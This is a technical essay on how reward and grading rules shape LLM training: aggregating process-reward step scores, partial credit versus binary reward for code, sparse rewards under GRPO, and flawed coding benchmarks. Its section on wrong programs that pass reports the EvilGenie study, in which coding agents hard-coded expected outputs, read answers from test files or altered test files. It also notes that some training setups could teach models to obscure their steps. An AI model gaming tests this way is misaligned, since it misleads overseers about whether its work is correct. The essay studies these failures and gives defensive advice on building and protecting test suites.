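Multiplying step scores can rank two solutions differently from taking the lowest step score. If one solution has forty steps scored 0.98 each and another has five steps scored 0.90 each, the product is 0.98⁴⁰, or 0.45, for the long solution and 0.90⁵, or 0.59, for the short one. The minimum is 0.98 for the long solution and 0.90 for the short one, which reverses the order.

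The product is the right rule if each score is an accurate probability that the step is correct and the steps fail independently. The long solution then really is more likely to contain an error. Without independence, all that follows from the step scores is a range:

$$1-\sum_i (1-s_i)\;\le\; P(\text{all correct})\;\le\;\min_i s_i$$

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. The range is 0.20 to 0.98 for the long solution and 0.50 to 0.90 for the short one, so either could be the safer choice. The top of the range is the minimum, which is exact when the risks coincide, for instance when all forty steps depend on the same reading of the question, that reading is 98% likely to be right, and nothing else can go wrong.

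The minimum also makes sense when the number of steps depends only on how the solution is written up. Suppose a grader gives 0.98 to any step in which it finds nothing wrong. The same proof then gets a product of 0.90 if the model writes it in five long steps and 0.45 if it writes it in forty short ones. Training on the product could therefore teach a model to merge or skip steps, which makes its work harder to check. But the minimum gives the same score to a solution with one doubtful step and a solution with twenty equally doubtful ones.

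The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product, removes the penalty for length, but it again lets sound steps compensate for a false one. The ten-step proof with the false lemma scores 0.73, and adding ninety more sound steps at 0.98 each raises the score to 0.95.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product and the geometric mean of step scores on identical pools of 32 solutions to math problems. Zheng deleted a necessary step from one solution, had a reward model score what remained, and replaced another candidate in the pool with the edited version. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, so the product can rise even though the solution is now incomplete. The edit changed the product's selection 9.6 percentage points more often than the geometric mean's. The product's selection changed more often with all seven reward models on both benchmarks, although the difference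 was statistically significant in only 11 of the 14 combinations. Zheng notes that a changed selection isn't necessarily worse. On unedited pools scored by the reward model Qwen-7B, each rule selected a correct answer for 447 of 500 easier problems. On 500 harder problems, the product selected 372 correct answers and the geometric mean 369.

Other comparisons have also found small differences. When *Let's Verify Step by Step* picked the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, the product chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems and the minimum for 77.6%. *Grounding the Score* (2026) found the geometric mean best or nearly best of five rules for choosing among eight solutions. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the plain average did slightly better than the minimum, but the paper adopts the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. These tests are weak evidence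 about which rule best identifies a valid proof, because they check only the final answer, and a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. The average may also do well because it is less sensitive to false alarms. If a grader has a 1% chance of wrongly failing each sound step, independently of the others, all-or-nothing scoring rejects about 63% of flawless 100-step proofs.

The rule also has to fit the meaning of the scores. Some reward models are trained to estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer from a given point. On a hard problem, the estimates along a good solution might be 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. Their product is 0.11, because it counts the initial difficulty several times. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that the last estimate already covers the whole solution, and reports that for such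 models it worked significantly better than the product or the minimum. For scores based on human labels or a judge model's verdicts, the product and the minimum worked better than the last score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for reward models that classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum for those that output other numbers.

### Which improvements each rule rewards

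So far the answers were fixed. In training, the model changes, and the aggregation rule determines which changes raise its score. Let $p_i$ now be the chance that the model's answer meets criterion $i$. With n criteria of equal weight, the expected sum is the average of the $p_i$, so its derivative with respect to each of them is 1/n. If the criteria are independent, the expected all-or-nothing score is the product of the $p_i$, and its derivative is

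$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p_i}\prod_j p_j=\prod_{j\ne i}p_j$$

Improving on one criterion therefore raises the expected score more when the model is more likely to meet all the others. Suppose the model meets each of nine easy criteria 95% of the time and one hard criterion 20% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the expected score rises when the model's success rate on a single criterion rises by one percentage point.

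| Rule | Hard criterion | One easy criterion | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.63 | 0.13 | 4.75 |
| Gate on the hard criterion, equal-weight sum of the rest | 0.95 | 0.02 | 43 |

Under all-or-nothing scoring, the ratio is 0.95/0.20, so the weakest criterion always matters most. The equal-weight sum rewards all improvements equally, although they are rarely equally difficult. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of medical advice, where a correct decision about how urgently someone needs care earns as much as a reminder to drink water. If the reminder is easier to learn, a model can raise its score more by adding reminders than by getting better at the decision. This argument is about what the score rewards and doesn't prove what training will do.

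All-or-nothing scoring barely reflects improvement when several criteria are hard. If the model meets each of five hard criteria only 20% of the time, it meets all ten criteria about once in 4,000 answers. Raising its success rate on one hard criterion by one percentage point then raises the expected score by only 0.0012 points, about 500 times less than before. A gate on all five hard criteria hardly helps, because the model passes it only about once in 3,100 answers.

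*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a compromise in which the grader applies all-or-nothing scoring within small groups of criteria and adds up the group scores. Suppose each of five groups contains one hard and one easy criterion. A one-point improvement is then worth 0.19 points on a hard criterion and 0.04 on an easy one. The ratio is still 4.75, but the signal is no longer tiny. But the groups can now compensate for one another, so an answer that fails one group can still score 0.8.

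### When almost every answer scores zero

GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of the scores, so even one success in a group of failures produces a strong update. The trouble is how seldom that success occurs. If the model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success among G independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

The chance that at least one of 16 samples succeeds is 81% at a success rate of 10%, 15% at 1%, and 0.4% in the example with five hard criteria. A model that gets each step right 95.5% of the time has a success rate of 1% on 100-step answers. Strict grading can therefore leave a fairly capable model with almost nothing to learn from. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all the criteria for a question into one group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers.

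Drawing more samples is the simplest remedy. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) derives that the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the success rate, so a 1% success rate means 100 attempts. *sGPO* (2026) uses 1/p as the ideal group size because it is the smallest size with one expected success. But at a 1% success rate, 37% of groups of 100 would still contain no successes. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 299 samples at that rate, compared with 29 at 10%.

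Developers can reduce the computation needed by distributing samples unevenly across questions. The method in *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) first draws a few answers to every question, then gives the remaining samples to the questions where they are most likely to produce a success. Its estimates start from a uniform prior, so a question with no successes so far still has an estimated success rate above zero and can receive more samples. It's hard to tell how much such methods help. According to *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), earlier comparisons did not test different balances between the number of questions and the number of samples per question, or tune the learning rate for each setup, and both can change which method looks better.

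Training on easier tasks first can raise the success rate itself. *DRIFT* (2026) treats success rates between 20% and 80% as medium difficulty. In that range, at least 83% of groups contain both successes and failures when each question is sampled eight times. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple mathematical model of an agent learning to hit a target. Easier tasks help only marginally if the reward rises gradually toward the target. But if only near hits earn a reward, learning time grows exponentially with the square of the starting distance from the target, so starting five target-widths away instead of three makes learning hundreds of times slower. In that case, the agent may be unable to learn without easier tasks.

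Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model had to find the path from the center of a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, to a given endpoint. It never succeeded, and training with all-or-nothing reward didn't help. Three methods meant for sparse rewards also failed. Two of them score each intermediate step by how often continuations from it succeed, so they give no signal when none do. Training still failed when a stronger model supplied continuations that sometimes succeeded.

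Mixing in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes did work. But when the easier graphs had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then guess, and when their branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. In both cases it learned the easy task and still failed the hard one. This result comes from one small model on one artificial task, but it shows that an easier task only helps if it requires the same skill as the hard one.

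Gates make the reward less sparse than all-or-nothing scoring if few requirements are mandatory and the model can meet them fairly often. But one wrong verdict on a mandatory requirement can wipe out all the other credit. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, trained two models on rubrics in which some criteria depend on others. For example, credit for using evidence should depend on the facts being right. Training with hard gates gave worse results than training with a plain sum on all three benchmarks, averaging 64.0 against 66.4 for one model and 64.1 against 66.6 for the other.

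Soft gates did better than both, at 72.6 and 73.9. A soft gate reduces the credit for a check according to how likely its prerequisite is to hold. For example, the judge might give "uses evidence" 0.9 but its prerequisite, "facts are right", only 0.3. A plain sum counts the full 0.9 for evidence, a hard gate with a threshold of 0.5 counts zero, and the soft gate, in its setting for strong prerequisites, counts 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. The benchmarks cover health, writing and law, where a partly good answer often has some value. For proofs, a soft gate would have to be much stricter.

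Small amounts of partial credit can separate answers even when none succeeds. Developers who use partial credit usually try to keep failed answers below correct ones. *PRISM* (2026), which scores solutions in order to select among them, keeps any solution with a wrong final answer below 0.3 and starts correct ones at 0.5. A cap like this gives less protection in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the scores. Four failed proofs with scores of 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 get advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as if their scores were 25 times as high.

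The credit stays small only if the group also contains a success. With scores of 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1.72, −0.42, −0.65 and −0.65, so training discourages the partly right proof, though less than the two that scored 0. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) points out that graded rewards can differ very slightly even in a group from which the model has nothing more to learn. To keep the effects of small differences small, a developer needs to leave out the division by the standard deviation or use a fixed divisor.

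Partial credit can also teach a model to avoid any move that temporarily takes it further from the target, even if that move would help it succeed later. *AlphaCNOT* (2026) trains a model to find short quantum circuits, first rewarding every move that brings the circuit's matrix closer to the target. To counter the greedy strategy this can teach, a second phase rewards only complete success. The two phases together did better than partial credit alone.

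### Different scores for training and reporting

A developer can choose whichever training score helps the model learn, and change it as the model improves. But a reported score has to measure how often the answers work. Suppose model A meets exactly nine of ten necessary requirements in every answer, while model B meets all ten in 90% of its answers and none in the rest. Both average 0.9, but A never produces a complete answer, while B does so nine times out of ten.

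For conjunctive answers, a report should therefore give the all-or-nothing pass rate as its main figure, along with the number of attempts allowed, and list the pass rate for each requirement next to it. For model A, the rates for each requirement would show whether it always fails the same one, which a developer might be able to fix, or a different one each time. The average training reward can't replace either figure, because it depends on the aggregation rule and a model may have raised it by earning points on easy requirements.

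## Scoring programs by their tests

A test for a program pairs an input with the output that a correct program should give. The grader runs the program on the input and records 1 if the output matches within the time limit and 0 if it doesn't. If a suite has K tests and $s_k$ is the result on test k, the program's pass rate is

$$r=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

A *binary reward* is 1 if the pass rate r is 1 and 0 otherwise, while the pass-rate reward is r itself. These are the all-or-nothing rule and the equal-weight sum again, except that tests are not parts of the program they check, whereas steps are parts of a proof. A pass rate of 84% doesn't mean that 84% of the program is right, because a single wrong line can make a program fail every test, and a program that is far too slow can pass most of them if most of the inputs are small.

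Benchmarks usually report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. To estimate it, evaluators sample n programs per problem, where n is at least k, and count the c programs that pass. They then average the following over all problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@k is estimated as 1 minus the chance that k programs, drawn without replacement from the n generated, all fail. If 2 of 16 programs pass, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@4 is 1 − 1001/1820, or 45%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.125)⁴ gives 41%, and its estimates are too low on average. Pass@1 matters to someone who will run the first program they get, while pass@16 matters only if somebody can tell which of the sixteen programs works.

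### Binary reward against pass-rate reward

Pass-rate reward looks like a remedy when few sampled programs pass every test. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models on 3,521 programming-contest problems and evaluated them on 403 others. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 programs per problem, and they kept every setting except the reward the same.

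They trained all three models with GRPO. They also trained their main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other programs in the group from each program's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
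| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Binary and pass-rate reward gave about the same pass@1 in three of the four comparisons, and binary reward was 2.2 points higher in the other. On pass@16, binary reward was about two points higher in all four. These gaps are small. Li and colleagues counted the test problems that the main model solved at least once in 16 attempts after GRPO training. It solved 15 only when trained with binary reward and 8 only when trained with pass-rate reward, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. The agreement between the four comparisons strengthens the evidence somewhat, though they all use the same test problems. The results are good evidence that pass-rate reward didn't help,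 and weaker evidence that it did harm.

Two refinements didn't change the overall result for the main model. Giving harder tests more weight produced a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. Using pass-rate reward for the first 256 updates and binary reward for the rest produced 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as binary reward throughout.

Li and colleagues found that many programs earned partial credit under pass-rate reward, but the model did not learn to solve more problems. Among the groups whose scores were not all equal, 77.5% had at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs scored strictly between 0 and 1. They therefore ruled out the explanation that pass-rate reward failed because most programs pass either all of the tests or none, which would make it nearly identical to all-or-nothing reward.

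### Why the extra signal didn't help

Li and colleagues then examined which direction partial credit moves the model. They took a checkpoint from early in a pass-rate run and selected problems on which none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test. Binary reward produces no update on such problems, so partial credit should be most useful there. Of these, they kept the 392 problems for which a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had found a program that passed every test.

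For each problem, they made one small GRPO update using the 16 failed programs and their pass rates. They then measured how the update changed the model's log-probability of writing the correct program:

$$\Delta=\log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}}\mid x)-\log \pi_{\theta}(y_{\text{full}}\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_{\text{full}}$ is the correct program, and $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\theta'}$ are the model before and after the update. A positive value means the model became more likely to write the correct program. The values clustered tightly around zero. When Li and colleagues added a rewritten copy of the correct program to the group, the values rose noticeably, so the measurement can detect progress.

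Repeating the measurement with one failed program at a time showed that, in many groups, some programs pushed the model toward the correct program and others pushed it away. These effects largely cancelled, which is why the total was so small.

One of their examples asks for a program that computes, for each cell in a grid, the product of the numbers in all the other cells, modulo 12,345. One sampled program multiplied all the numbers into one enormous integer and then divided it by each number in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time on one. Another program was closer to an efficient solution but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. Rewarding programs by their pass rate therefore reinforced the first approach, which could never pass every test, and discouraged the second, which needed a small fix.

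GRPO can reward a program that fails some tests as strongly as a correct one. If a slow program scores 0.84 and three others score 0.2, their advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, the same as for one correct program and three that fail every test. RLOO would give the slow program an advantage of 0.64, compared with 1 for a correct program among three that fail every test. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference may also explain why pass-rate reward sped up early learning under GRPO but much less under RLOO.

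To find out how common such cases are, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. It labeled programs *helpful* if they were close to the correct program and probably fixable with a small patch, and *harmful* if they used a different core algorithm, were too slow, or relied on tricks that happened to fit the tests. Of the 392 problems, 318 had programs of both types. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than any helpful one. In 225 of the 392 (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage.

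The 36.5% figure is fairly robust. With other prompts and with GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 28.8% to 37.4%. The 57.4% figure is less robust, since the seven other combinations of judge and prompt gave between 21.5% and 41.9%. Hiding the pass rate from DeepSeek-R1 was enough to lower it to 41.9%. Both measurements also depend on one reference program per problem. If a failed program used a different algorithm that could have been made to work, the judge might label it harmful and the probability measurement might miss the progress. Even at the lowest figures, though, pass rates often favor the wrong program.

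### Where partial credit does help

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, got the opposite result with a different kind of partial credit. Their grader runs the tests in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. If a program passes k* tests before that, its reward is

$$R=\left(\frac{k^*}{K}\right)^2$$

A program that first fails on the sixth of ten tests has passed half of them, and squaring that fraction gives a reward of 0.25. Squaring makes later tests worth more than early ones. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-2507 separately with this reward, the unsquared fraction, and a binary reward, and measured pass@1 on two sets of problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

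| Training | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| Binary reward | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Tests passed before the first failure | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| The same, squared | 70.4% | 61.6% |

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Fu and colleagues sampled 8 programs per problem, while Li and colleagues sampled 16. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 8 contains no success 66% of the time, compared with 44% for a group of 16. Nearly half of Fu and colleagues' training tasks also asked the model to revise one of its own earlier programs, and most of those programs were wrong. Successes may therefore have been rarer in their runs, which would fit with how little binary reward improved the model. They also did not test the plain pass rate, so their results don't directly contradict Li and colleagues'.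 An experiment that varied only the number of samples per problem would show how much of the disagreement is due to that number.

Partial credit is also useful when the tests may be wrong. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a model write extra tests for about 3,300 contest problems and removed the tests with invalid inputs. When they checked by hand, about 10% of the remaining tests were still invalid. If such tests were spread evenly, only about 1.5% of 40-test suites would contain none. Correct programs would then rarely pass a whole suite unless they also happened to give the expected output on the invalid inputs.

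Their reward is 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and a tenth of the pass rate for anything in between. A correct program that fails one invalid test out of 40 gets 0.0975, far below 1.1 but more than the 0.05 for a program that fails twenty. This reward raised Qwen3-32B's score on LiveCodeBench to 68.4%, from 67.8% with binary reward. Without the filter, more tests were invalid and the gain was larger, from 66.0% to 67.2%. This is consistent with partial credit protecting against bad tests, but differences of around one point could easily come from chance.

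None of these rules reliably handles slow programs. Suppose a suite has 100 tests, ordered from smallest to largest. One program is correct but too slow to pass the last 16. Another uses the right method but has a bug that makes it fail 60 tests, including the first.

| Program | Binary | Pass rate | Squared, up to first failure | Small partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too slow | 0 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.084 |
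| Right method with a bug | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

Every form of partial credit gives the slow program the higher score. Putting the large tests first would lower its score under the squared rule, but then nearly every program from a weak model might score zero.

Credit for signs of progress other than tests needs even more care. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs and 0.6 if it prints anything, to help models that compute an answer but don't print it. A program that only prints "hello" therefore gets 0.6. Their best model passed at least one test on 1 of 20 problems, and they didn't compare this scheme with binary reward, so their results don't show whether such credit is worth the risk.

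For developers who want complete programs, binary reward is a sensible default once the model solves a reasonable share of the problems. Partial credit makes more sense at the start of training or when tests are unreliable. Li and colleagues' two-stage run suggests developers can use partial credit early and drop it later without hurting the final result. Coding agents can also be rewarded for individual steps if there is a way to judge them.

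### Wrong programs that pass

Even binary reward is only as good as the tests. If a bug affects a fraction q of possible inputs and the suite has m tests with independent random inputs, the chance that every test misses the bug is

$$(1-q)^m$$

A program with a bug that affects 1% of inputs has a 95% chance of passing five random tests, a 61% chance of passing 50 and a 5% chance of passing 300. Any number of random tests with inputs of ordinary size may fail to reveal a bug that affects only extremely large ones, such as the midpoint overflow in binary search.

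Small test suites are common in training data. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues found that about 4,000 problems in a widely used contest set had five tests or fewer. They report that rewards from poor suites can leave a model worse at programming than before training. A suite without large inputs also accepts programs that give correct answers too slowly, which Ye and colleagues call *slow positives*.

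Agents that check their work against a few visible tests run into the same problem. Fu and colleagues compared two ways of using their trained model, each with up to 16 attempts per problem. An agent that stopped at the first program to pass the visible tests solved 64.7% of the LiveCodeBench v6 problems. Another kept rechecking its work until it had passed the visible tests eight times in a row, and it solved 67.8%. The extra checking broke a correct program on only 2.3% of problems.

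Weak tests also distort pass@k, because every additional sample is another chance for a wrong program to pass the tests. If a model can't solve a problem but each wrong program has a 1% chance of passing, the problem counts as solved 1% of the time under pass@1 and 15% of the time under pass@16.

A model can also pass tests without trying to solve the problem, which is a form of *reward hacking*. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder that also contained most of the tests and the script that ran them. The agents could read and edit everything in the folder. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the expected outputs into its program or read them from the test file 2.1% of the time. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 did so 0.7% of the time. Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never did,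 but it altered the test files before testing in 0.7% of cases.

Partial shortcuts were much more common for one agent. On 20.7% of the sound problems, Claude Code wrote a program that might pass many tests but was not a general solution. One such program searched every possibility when n was 3 or less and printed 0 for anything larger, guessing that most large tests had the answer 0. Gabor and colleagues class these programs as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking, since an agent might reasonably offer one as its best effort. A grader can reject them without deciding whether they are reward hacking.

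The usual defense against shortcuts is to hide some of the tests. Gabor and colleagues hid 30% of them, up to ten per problem, and the benefit was small. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed both the visible and the hidden tests because the hidden ones had the same gaps. Some honest attempts passed every visible test but failed a hidden one, usually because of an overlooked edge case or slow code. A model that read the program and looked for shortcuts detected more shortcuts than the hidden tests did. People reviewed mainly the programs that some method had flagged, so the experiment provides little evidence about shortcuts that every method missed. The agents are from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

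### Correct programs that fail

The other nine problems in *EvilGenie* had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. One problem is to find any pair of positive integers (A, M) such that N is the smallest positive n for which Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M. For N = 1, every pair (A, 1) is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). On these nine problems, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems are too few for reliable rates, but the contrast with the other 145 is large. When no honest program can pass a test, the model has an incentive to cheat, and a binary reward reinforces only the cheating.

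Tests from real software projects have similar flaws. *SWE-bench Verified* consists of 500 problems that developers reported and fixed in open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix. Its change has to pass the tests written for the original fix and older tests that check that nothing else has broken. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these problems.

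In 35.5% of the problems examined, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test suite for the code checker pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails before any test can run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description didn't request. The original fix for one problem in the mathematics library SymPy resolved three separate reports, and its tests cover all three, but the model is given only one.

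The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be passed legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A higher score could also reflect memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them it recalled the name of a required parameter from the project's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, which implies that these were in its training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

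It later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems, and engineers judged 249 of them broken. A separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken problems. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, but the best model passed 80.3% of it. If that estimate is right, the model passed at least a third of the broken problems, through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

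The two audits were suited to finding different errors. The audit of SWE-bench Verified examined only problems that o3 often failed, so it could find tests that reject correct programs but would miss most tests that accept wrong ones. In SWE-bench Pro, engineers judged tests that accept incomplete fixes to be the main fault in 9.4% of all problems, while the agents judged them to be the main fault in 4.1%. The agents seem to have been worse at noticing what the tests failed to check.

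### Would a maintainer merge it?

A program can be correct but unsuitable for the project it was written for. In an open-source project, a maintainer reviews each proposed change, called a pull request (PR), and decides whether to merge it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 such changes.

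Maintainers don't always agree, even about good code, so METR also had them review changes written by people and used the results to adjust the AI merge rate. If maintainers accepted 70% of the human changes and 35% of the AI ones, the adjusted rate would be 50%. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, daily.dev's summary of the study, gives an average gap of 24 percentage points between the test scores and the maintainers' merge rates. It lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code, and failure to do the main job as reasons for rejection.

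These reasons differ in seriousness. A change that doesn't fix the problem contains a fatal error that the tests missed. Poor style can often be fixed, and a human developer would normally get a chance to do that after review. METR's agents didn't get that chance, and METR doesn't treat its result as a limit on what they can do. The changes came from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The study shows that test scores overstated how much of the agents' work was ready to use, but not that half of it was worthless.

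*FrontierCode*, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades code by whether it could be merged into the project. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote problems for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would accept. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says the grading combines hidden tests with a rubric written by the maintainers, which covers correct behavior, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. Cognition reports 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-bench Pro. Because applying a rubric takes judgment that running tests does not, Cognition also tries to fool its own graders and has a researcher check every problem by hand.

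Mergeability is the right standard for a change to a shared project, where other people have to maintain the code. For a script that will run only once, correct output may be enough. When both correctness and mergeability matter, a grader can reject any program that fails the tests, then use a rubric to score the qualities the tests don't cover.

### Building and auditing a test suite

The failures above suggest an order of work for anyone who writes tests for training or evaluation.

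1. **List the requirements.** Write down the allowed inputs, the time limit and every behavior that the tests will check, and make sure that the problem description includes them all. This would have exposed the missing function name in pylint and the two missing reports in SymPy.

2. **Generate varied inputs.** Ye and colleagues have a model write programs that produce ordinary, extreme and deliberately difficult inputs. Where a full-size input is impractical, test the risky part directly. For the binary search bug, that means calling the midpoint calculation with two large positions instead of building a list of a billion items.

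3. **Check the tests against the rules.** Run a validator that rejects forbidden inputs, and inspect a sample by hand, since Zhang and colleagues' validator let many through. Then run a trusted solution to get the expected outputs. If several answers are valid, write a checker for the required property. For the pairs (A, M), it can confirm that A^N − 1 is a multiple of M and that this fails when N is replaced by N/p for each prime p that divides N.

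4. **Run correct programs that work in different ways.** All of them should pass. If one fails, either the program has an undiscovered bug or a test demands something unnecessary.

5. **Run wrong programs.** Include slow solutions, programs with hard-coded answers and, as Zhang and colleagues do, programs that are nearly right. Record how many get through, and add tests until few do. Ye and colleagues' suites caught 93% of the wrong programs they tried, but those came from models imitating programmers of different skill levels, and a model in training may make other mistakes. When cutting the suite down to save time, keep tests that catch different errors.

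6. **Protect the tests.** Store the official tests and the script that runs them where the model can't edit them, and run its program in a separate process so that it can't replace the grading code. Hide some of the tests, and have a person or another model read passing programs for special cases.

7. **Audit passes as well as failures.** Start with problems that every model fails, which may have tests that are too strict, and with passes by models that usually fail similar problems, which may point to weak tests or memorized answers. Have reviewers form their own opinion before they see the automated verdict, as OpenAI's engineers did. Include some randomly chosen results too, because a filter can miss whole types of error.

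8. **Repeat the audit during training.** Training reinforces whatever passes, so a rare trick that the suite accepts can become common. If the reward keeps rising while the score on independently written tests stays flat, read the newest passing programs before training any further.

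## Rewarding the result or each step

On math problems, outcome supervision usually means comparing the final answer with a known one and ignoring the steps that led to it. Process supervision takes more work, because something has to judge every step.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on the final answer with feedback on each step, using grade-school word problems. Both gave similar rates of wrong final answers, and feedback on the final answer needed fewer labels. But ensuring that right answers came from sound reasoning required either feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.4% of those from their best system contained reasoning errors, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system. Their step-scoring model estimated whether all the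 steps so far were correct, so its last score covered the whole solution.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues moved to competition problems and collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. They trained a reward model on these judgments and multiplied its step scores to rate each solution. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer. The paper used these scores only to choose among finished solutions. Training a model on step scores is a harder test of the reward model, because the model being trained can learn to write whatever scores well, correct or not.

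### Where step labels come from

Human readers give the most direct labels, but they are slow and expensive. A strong model costs less but is still expensive. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that scoring every step with a strong model would take about 200 model calls per training problem, with ten solutions of twenty steps each.

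Steps can also be scored without a human grader. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the known answer. If three of eight do, the step scores 0.375. This estimates the model's chance of reaching the right answer from that point, not whether the step is correct. An incorrect step scores well if the model tends to notice and fix the error, and a correct step can score zero if the problem is very hard.

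*ProcessBench* tests whether a step checker can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists results for two checkers built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The one trained on human labels scored 56.5 out of 100, and the one trained on continuation labels scored 28.9, though their training data also differed in other ways. A newer method that cleans up continuation labels reached 61.7 with a newer base model.

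Formal checks, such as Lean's, are the most reliable source. They need neither a reader nor a known answer, but they work only for formal proofs.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Process supervision is worth the effort mainly if models often reach right answers through wrong reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Right Is Not Enough* that they often do. The researchers gave olympiad-style problems to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for correct final answers, and had mathematics graduate students check the reasoning in three rounds of review. The table covers the 146 problems that ask for an answer rather than a proof.

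| Source | Problems | Right answers | Sound solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

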